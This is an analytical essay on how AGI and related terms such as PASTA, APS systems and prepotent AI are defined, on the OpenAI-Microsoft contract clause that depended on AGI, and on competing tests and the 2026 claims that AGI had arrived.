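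The best public models of 2026 come closest to being APS systems. They do superhuman work in parts of mathematics and carry out long tasks as agents, and OpenAI gives its own model a "critical" rating for cybersecurity. They can also explain what a program could do with more computing power. It is less clear how far they use that knowledge in their own plans. Carlsmith warned that planning might be hard to detect, so a system that meets his definition of APS could already be on sale without anyone being sure of it.

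### Danger spread over people and institutions

These definitions all describe properties of AI systems, but planning and awareness might be spread across an organisation. A company might use one program to forecast prices, another to find weaknesses in rivals' computers and a third to write persuasive messages. None of the programs understands the company's purpose. The directors set the aims, and the managers connect the programs. The company as a whole could plan, understand power and outperform any human competitor without any of its machines being an APS system.

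Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He allows many smaller systems to make up one APS system, even if none of them plans on its own. But he counts organisations made up largely of people as human, and argues that human abilities and values limit what they can do. This is a reasonable way to isolate his subject, and he acknowledges that these limits don't make human groups harmless. Still, someone could inspect every machine in the imaginary company, find no APS system and underestimate how dangerous the company is.

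Critch and Krueger pay more attention to danger that has no single source. In one example, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the system becomes prepotent although neither group built a prepotent system. They also cite the unplanned stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which competing firms' trading programs contributed.

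The definition of prepotent AI also has a gap, though. Suppose companies come to depend on AI that is slowly making the planet uninhabitable, and each keeps using it because the others do. They could all stop if they agreed to, so the AI isn't prepotent. Critch and Krueger recognise such cases, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does, and set them aside as a separate category. For anyone who thinks failures of cooperation are the main danger, that category may matter more than prepotent AI.

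The objection therefore doesn't refute the arguments, but it does limit how useful the terms are. An inspector's failure to find a dangerous system is some evidence about the AI systems, but much weaker evidence about the people and businesses around them.

### Does a hazard definition assume its conclusion?

Another complaint is that these terms include the danger in their definitions. The clearest example is "misaligned prepotent AI", which means AI that people can neither stop nor survive. Deploying it would lead to extinction by definition, but that doesn't establish whether such AI is possible or whether anyone will build it.

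Critch and Krueger argue separately that prepotent AI is probably possible, because there is no reason why evolution should have made humans the best conceivable controllers of their environment. This seems right, but it only supports the claim that such AI is possible, and having a name for it is not a reason to expect it. Their definition is also hard for developers to test for before deployment, because it depends on what would happen afterwards. One failure they list is that a team doesn't recognise its own system as prepotent until it is too late.

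The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's definition. His three properties don't imply that a system will harm anyone, and he put the probability of two of the premises connecting them to catastrophe below 50%. He does assume that planning and strategic awareness matter for risk. Someone who thinks that AI systems won't have anything like objectives, or that objectives don't lead to power-seeking, has no reason to sort AI by those properties. But they can still understand the definition and assign a lower probability to the premise they reject.

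Aguirre's definition falls between the two. It uses autonomy, generality and intelligence, which people can at least try to measure and which can be described without referring to harm. His claim that a superhuman combination of them would be inherently uncontrollable needs a separate defence. Lawmakers who based a law on his definition would be assuming that claim is true.

### Why the precise terms stayed obscure

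"AGI" is in company charters and newspaper headlines, while PASTA, APS and prepotence have remained mostly in specialist writing. There is little evidence about why, and most of it is anecdotal.

Even writers who had worked out a careful definition chose a more familiar term or an image when they wanted to reach more people. Karnofsky apologised for the name PASTA in a footnote, saying it would make the series slightly more fun to read, and he still put "transformative AI" in the title. When Carlsmith shortened his report for an academic volume, he wrote in the conclusion of building "something akin to a second advanced species". Aguirre, who complains that nobody has defined AGI well, used the term anyway and also compared AGI to a second species.

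The remaining explanations are conjecture. A vague term lets people who disagree about the details sign the same statement or work for the same company, whereas "APS system" invites an argument about what planning is. A precise term for a hazard, such as "prepotent AI", is also hard to use in marketing. Finally, anyone who uses one of these terms has to explain it first, and most conversations don't allow time for that. These explanations are all plausible, but they would lead to the same result, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

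The ideas may have spread further than the names. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers much the same worry as PASTA, in language better suited to formal company documents. Karnofsky's term may not have influenced it, because the worry about machines that improve machines goes back at least to I. J. Good.

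## AGI as a company's goal and a clause in a contract

Unlike PASTA or prepotent AI, AGI became something that companies set out to build. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI for a book in about 2002, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. On an early version of its website, OpenAI described its work as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence."

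This was still an unusual thing to say. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a March 2019 blog post, Brockman and Sutskever recalled that progress in AI had stalled several times in 60 years and that people had come to think the field wouldn't deliver. They thought deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, had produced enough steady progress since 2012 to make AGI worth taking seriously, though they couldn't say how far away it was.

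By then AGI was in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defined the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The goal also became a reason to raise money. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars and was setting up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

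### The charter's definition, word by word

In the charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," and most of the terms in that definition have more than one reasonable reading.

The charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous", so it is unclear whether the term covers only a system that can run a project for a month unaided or also one that needs a manager's approval for every purchase. Eleven months after the charter, Brockman and Sutskever instead wrote "automated systems", a phrase broad enough to include ordinary payroll software.

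"Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialised programs might qualify together, as they could under Nilsson's employment test. But VentureBeat quotes another version of OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system", which seems to require a single system to qualify on its own.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional translator but costs a thousandth as much outperforms the translator only on cost. Matching people isn't enough under any of these readings.

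In OpenAI's charter, "humans" could mean typical workers, the best specialists or whole teams. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters commentary in The Daily Star, raises the question of what "most people" means, but that phrase isn't in the charter, which applies "most" to the work. A system that was better than 90 percent of people at every job would meet the commentary's version of the definition but could fail the charter's if "humans" means the best specialists.

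"Most" is probably the hardest word to interpret, because the charter doesn't say whether to count tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 60 farm workers who earn $5,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $20,000 each. A machine that outperforms only the office workers can do 40 percent of the jobs, but those jobs pay $800,000 of the $1.1 million in total wages, or 73 percent.

"Economically valuable" leaves out looking after one's own children, though a nursery pays people to do the same thing. What employers pay for also changes. They once paid people to do long calculations by hand, but stopped when machines could do them. If the definition covers only what people still do for pay, each job that a machine takes over no longer counts, and AGI gets further away as AI improves. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI avoids this problem by fixing the list of jobs as of 2016.

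The charter doesn't say whether "work" includes physical labour. If it does, AGI may not be possible until there are good robots. Another question in the commentary is whether anyone could measure performance without real-world use, particularly where law or ethics slows that use. For example, a hospital can't easily find out whether a machine outperforms surgeons if the machine isn't allowed to operate on patients.

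This vagueness does little harm in a mission statement, which only has to set a general direction, but it matters much more when money depends on the definition.

### The Microsoft agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from then on. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. The six people then on the board could therefore end Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology it was paying for.

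A charity that expected to build something enormously powerful, and had promised it to humanity, had good reason to include a clause that kept it from selling the rights in advance. But the charter's definition of AGI did little to help the two companies decide when the clause applied.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a profit threshold for AGI. Under the wording that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the test in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to pass both.

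The figure apparently came from the caps on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. It makes most sense as protection for investors, since OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's access to its technology until its systems could earn enough to pay them all what they were owed. The test was also less exact than it looks, because it required only the *ability* to generate the profits. Somebody would still have had to forecast them, and OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

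Ability and profit can easily come apart, as the five cases show.

| Case | The charter's definition | The $100 billion test on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it does one kind of work | Possibly, if enough governments bought it |
| Remote worker | No, it matches people without outperforming them | Possibly, depending on its owner's profit margin |
| Costly scientist | No, it works only in science | Only if a few answers were worth far more than they cost |
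| Researcher without goals | No, research is a small part of paid work | Very likely |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Probably not, given their weakness at ordinary work | Arguable, since it depends on a forecast |

The surveillance system could pass the profit test without being able to hold a conversation. This is a good reason to think the two companies meant the profit test to supplement the charter's definition, not replace it.

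### When the party that benefits also decides

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and its own board had the power to do so. The company's 2019 rules addressed part of this problem by allowing only directors without a financial stake to vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But those directors were responsible for the nonprofit, which stood to receive everything above the investors' caps, so they weren't neutral either. The commentator Siegler called the arrangement "a huge conflict of interest".

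Microsoft had the opposite incentive. According to Futurism's summary of 2025 reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. OpenAI had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent, although software engineering is far from most of the world's economically valuable work. Microsoft executives thought the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable.

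Each man may have been sincere. The trouble is that outsiders learn less from a declaration when the speaker gains by making it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company has built AGI. A neutral panel would announce AGI 90 percent of the time if the company had built it, and 5 percent of the time if it hadn't. An interested board would announce it 90 percent of the time if true and 45 percent if false. After an announcement by the panel and by the board respectively, the probabilities should be

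$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67 \qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.45} \approx 0.18$$

With these invented numbers, the board's announcement is weak evidence even though the board misses real cases no more often than the panel does. A vague definition makes false announcements more likely, because directors can choose a generous reading of "most" without lying. It also makes false denials by Microsoft more likely, because Microsoft can choose a strict reading.

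The clause could also matter without a declaration by the board. OpenAI could raise the possibility of one in any negotiation with Microsoft, which would have had to consider what it might lose.

The charter gave OpenAI a reason to read "AGI" strictly when judging a rival's systems, even though it would gain from a loose reading when judging its own. The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing if another project nears AGI, and OpenAI would decide whether that had happened.

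### From a panel of experts to fixed dates

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI's board, would have the final decision on any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The terms also reduced the effect of a declaration, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, though that access would expire after 2030 even without a declaration.

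A panel has less reason to interpret "AGI" loosely, but it still needs a definition. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Siegler asked who would be on it. Experts who disagree about AGI in print would presumably also disagree on a panel, so whoever picked the members could largely determine the answer.

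The panel apparently never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they published new terms that don't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder also reported this.

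| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

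As far as is publicly known, the April terms still apply in December 2026. Microsoft made about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The published figures don't separate revenue sharing from other business, such as renting computers to OpenAI, so readers can't work out from them what the old clause would have been worth.

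The timing matters for how people read later claims. When Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, apparently no money under the contract depended on that opinion anymore, though he still had a new model to promote.

### The case for AGI as a goal

The goal helped OpenAI recruit. Brockman and Sutskever's post ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, and one of them writes that making AGI go well is "the most important problem I can imagine contributing towards." But a goal that attracts talented people also attracts competitors, and the charter warned of a race without time for safety precautions.

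A shared name can also help people prepare. Brockman and Sutskever argued that work on AGI's risks should come before AGI, because powerful systems are hard to change once people are using them, just as it is hard to add security to the internet. A company also needs a name for AGI to make a promise about what it will do when AGI is near, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing. That promise has become less prominent. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) has no equivalent. Altman says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, "other AGI efforts" and others before going further. The word "AGI" appears twice in that document, without a definition, and twelve times in the charter.

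The best argument for the term, in my view of the evidence above, would be honesty about the ambition.

When a company says openly that it plans to build AI that outperforms people at most paid work, the public can object to that specific goal, which a blander mission statement would hide.

### Criticisms of the word

Replacing the term AGI with something precise would resolve some criticisms of it but not others. Altman's complaint is one it would resolve, since he wanted a clearer target and had no objection to the project. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", less than three months before his company signed a contract that depended on it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that in October he said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to define what that means, than to try to satisfy everyone with a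 definition of AGI.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that the term makes worse. Several come from vagueness. People who use the same word assume that they share a goal when they don't. Researchers make claims about AGI that no experiment could refute, because nobody has said what would count against them. And developers who promise a "general" tool can put off deciding what it is for. The Microsoft agreement is good evidence for the first of these, since two companies worked together for years under a contract that used the word while their leaders disagreed about what it applied to.

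Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement for AGI as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They share co-author Yann LeCun's view that humans aren't general. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly by the standard of computers. They want a goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Their table of faulty definitions includes the charter's wording twice, once credited to a different paper. One entry objects that the definition isn't really general, and the other that testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks.

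They define superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and that can fill gaps where people have no ability. The main change is from what a system can already do to what it can learn. This is an improvement because researchers could measure how quickly a system picks up a new task, even before it has mastered every job.

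But "important" is at least as vague as "economically valuable", and "anything important" is stricter than the charter's "most". Testing a system against this standard would also require a long and growing list of tasks. None of the five test cases clearly qualifies, because their descriptions cover what the systems can do but very little of what they could learn.

Their case for specialisation is also weaker than their case against the word "general". They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is very good at the problems people have, which are a tiny and far from random part of all possible problems.

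### Criticisms of the project

Companies that pursued SAI would still be trying to build machines that surpass people, so switching to SAI wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks they shouldn't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to the goal itself. They argue that incentives or luck can lead a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit, and give the charter's emphasis on economic value as an example. Even a precise test of economic performance wouldn't show whether people want machines to do that work, or who should decide. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if researchers need a single goal, but that is even vaguer than AGI. Their main recommendation, to pursue many specific goals, is more useful.

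Hanna and Bender claim that definitions of AGI serve the finances of those who build it, and their claim concerns both the word and the project. The reported $100 billion test is a very direct example, but it shows only that money shaped one definition. The contract is not evidence for or against companies' ability to build machines that do most paid work.

The same gap weakens a broader argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Ordinary hype creates the impression that an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise, so investors can go on believing it, and it is vague enough to survive failures that would ruin a narrower one. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that venture capital benefits from this uncertainty, and that the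 resulting story helps private companies escape democratic control.

This account plausibly explains how a vague goal can keep attracting money. It is a much weaker guide to whether the goal is achievable, since investors can also profit from predictions that come true. It also doesn't fit everyone who takes AGI seriously. Aguirre, for example, uses the term to argue for much stricter rules. A company can partly answer the criticism by setting a date. If OpenAI has no automated AI researcher by March 2028, people will be able to say that Altman missed the target, as long as he has defined the term beforehand.

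## How AGI is measured, and the claims that it has arrived

Researchers have proposed three main ways to check whether a system is AGI. Google DeepMind grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety adapts tests that psychologists use on people. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new. In September 2026, when all three methods already existed, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived without citing any test.

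### Google DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examined nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both breadth and quality. It should leave out physical tasks but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Demonstrating that a system can do the tasks should be enough, without deploying it. The tests should resemble tasks that people value. Finally, the definition should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

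They turned these principles into a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
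| 3. Expert | Top 10 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Top 1 percent | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it can be much better at some. Shane Legg worked on both this framework and Google DeepMind's 2026 report, but the report sets a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to beat tens of thousands of experts working together.

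Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark, and they declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they guessed it would be very high but below 100 percent. They also wrote that a tester can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows some failures. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 review, describes another objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose replacing the grid's two columns, narrow and general, with five degrees of generality.

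A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. For example, a company could build a Virtuoso AGI and let it respond only when asked a question. OpenAI's charter makes this distinction between ability and autonomy harder to express because it defines AGI as "highly autonomous".

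### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the grid lacks. It defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI.

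| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking results are the zeros for storing memories. In one sample question, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a very long record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality.

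The total can mislead too. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, yet it would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging for this reason. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which hides two years of obvious progress. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores. The problem affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, but not their definition of AGI, since a system can only reach 100 by having no gaps.

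Tests designed for people may not measure the same things in machines, as Morris and colleagues had warned two years earlier. A person who gets full marks in mathematics can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, so an examiner doesn't need to test that separately. GPT-5 had the mathematical ability without the memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list also leaves out some human abilities in the underlying theory, including smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues omitted these on purpose because they wanted to assess the mind and not the body.

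### Chollet's view: measure the learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because with unlimited training or built-in knowledge a developer can produce a system that is highly skilled at one task and useless at anything new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were. If one beginner reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games and another reaches it after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense.

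The ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice with problems that are new to the test-taker, easy for people and hard for AI. The first two versions are puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private test. Each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The third version gives the player an unfamiliar game without instructions and counts the actions needed to finish each level.

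AI has caught up quickly. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, scored 37.6 percent on the second version. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent on that version and 100 percent on the third. It also listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and a Gemini 4 model from Google above 97 percent on the third.

Those near-perfect scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".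 Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW had also published this comparison. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems reasonable to preserve a model's reasoning when comparing it with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize reports results with both, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard one.

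The number of actions is closer to what Chollet cared about. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, using OpenAI's own harness, took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But the count covers only experience inside the game. Before its first move, Astra had already been trained on more than 100,000 chips in OpenAI's largest training run, and under Chollet's definition that training has to be taken into account. The result shows that Astra learns new games efficiently given its training, but not that it is as efficient a learner as a person overall.

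ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

### One model, two answers

GPT-6 Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on the Google DeepMind grid, the label ChatGPT already had in 2023. Under the ten-ability definition, it is AGI only if it gets full marks on all ten abilities. Two people can therefore agree about everything Astra does and still cite different published schemes to support opposite claims about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues consider Competent, the level above Emerging, to be what most people mean by AGI.

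The schemes can also lead to different conclusions about a single ability. Morris and colleagues require general systems to learn new skills, and Astra's success in unfamiliar games is good evidence that it can. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system retains what it learns for days. If the examiner refused to count saved notes as memory, Astra could meet the first requirement and fail the second based on the same games.

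| Case | Google DeepMind's grid | Ten abilities | ARC Prize's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | Narrow AI, perhaps superhuman | No | No, it can't learn other skills |
| Remote worker | Competent AGI | Probably | Unclear, since nobody has said how it learns |
| Costly scientist | Virtuoso, but hard to call narrow or general | No, it is far too slow | Unclear outside science |
| Researcher without goals | High performance, used as a consultant | Possibly | Possibly |
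| Best public models of late 2026 | At least Emerging AGI | Not on current evidence | Not established |

The costly scientist shows why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted more columns than just "narrow" and "general". A machine that has mastered every science but nothing else is hardly narrow, but it isn't fully general either. Its slowness would also lower its score on the ten-ability test, however good its answers were. In a game scored by the number of actions taken, though, it could think for a year before each move without being penalized.

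### The claims

The argument that AGI already exists is older than Astra. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said that the language models of the time qualified because they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system able to do it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. Human abilities don't depend on language in this way, since people can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess.

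Morris and colleagues replied in 2023 that generality isn't enough if the answers are unreliable. A model that attempts every kind of mathematics and often gets it wrong is general, but most people wouldn't pay for it. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection, close to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, but faster.

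On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

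Five days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Making the announcement twice in one year suggests that Huang sets a low threshold for AGI, though his interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong.

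### What the tests say about Astra

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra with the tests others had proposed. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Nobody had run some of the oldest proposed tests on Astra, including Turing's imitation game, so for those the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The available scores varied widely. Astra got 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

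The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. An outsider could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was closer to AGI than Astra.

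The AGI Society also included a list by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to this list in reply to Huang. One advantage of the list is that they set the pass mark in advance.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, earned 65 percent of the marks on average.

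In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust any attempt to judge whether a system is AGI from a benchmark score.

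But Epoch's result doesn't refute Brockman. Its tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff are probably much better at this work than the median skilled adult in Google DeepMind's grid. A model could fall short of every employee at Epoch and still be a Competent AGI. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The result does rule out, for now, the stronger idea that a company like Epoch could replace its researchers with the best public models and notice no difference.

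Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, made a more careful claim of this kind in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defined AGI first, so readers who prefer another definition can see exactly where they disagree with him. His definition was AI that can equal the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, which he noted leaves out most actual jobs because they involve other people and the physical world. His verdict on Fable 5.2 was "almost", since it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

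### Will people ever agree that AGI is here?

One explanation for this disagreement comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these words still argue about what they apply to. Calling something art or a democracy is partly a way of praising it, so more facts about a painting won't end an argument over whether it is art.

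*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies this to AGI. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, and it has many parts that people can rank differently. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and judged it by five families of definition. Only the purely performance-based family supported the claim. Google DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definitions needed evidence about jobs that wasn't available. This is an illustration, since one person chose and scored the definitions. The sources are from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts could change with newer models.

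AGI fits Gallie's account only partly, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Gallie thought that the parties to such a dispute all admire the same example and argue over who follows it best. The obvious example for AGI is the human mind, but Yampolskiy and LeCun deny that humans have general intelligence.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers a simpler explanation. He compares reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Nobody in Chicago thinks they have arrived, but as the car gets close, the passengers start arguing. One says San Jose counts, and another won't be satisfied until they can see the Golden Gate Bridge. The name "Bay Area" was always vague, but that didn't matter until they were nearly there.

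Both accounts fit the arguments of 2026. If Irving's comparison is right, the arguments should fade as AI improves, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco doubts that they are in the Bay Area. But if AGI is an essentially contested concept, people will keep arguing however capable AI becomes.

Irving's account seems better for most of the disputes described here, which are about how many tasks count, how skilled the people in the comparison are, and whether notes are a form of memory. A system that got all 100 points, outperformed everyone on the grid and learned new skills faster than people do would settle these disputes without anyone having to concede. Gallie's account is better for the disputes that would remain. Someone who won't call a machine intelligent unless it is conscious, or creative in a way they admire, doesn't have to change their mind because of a test score.

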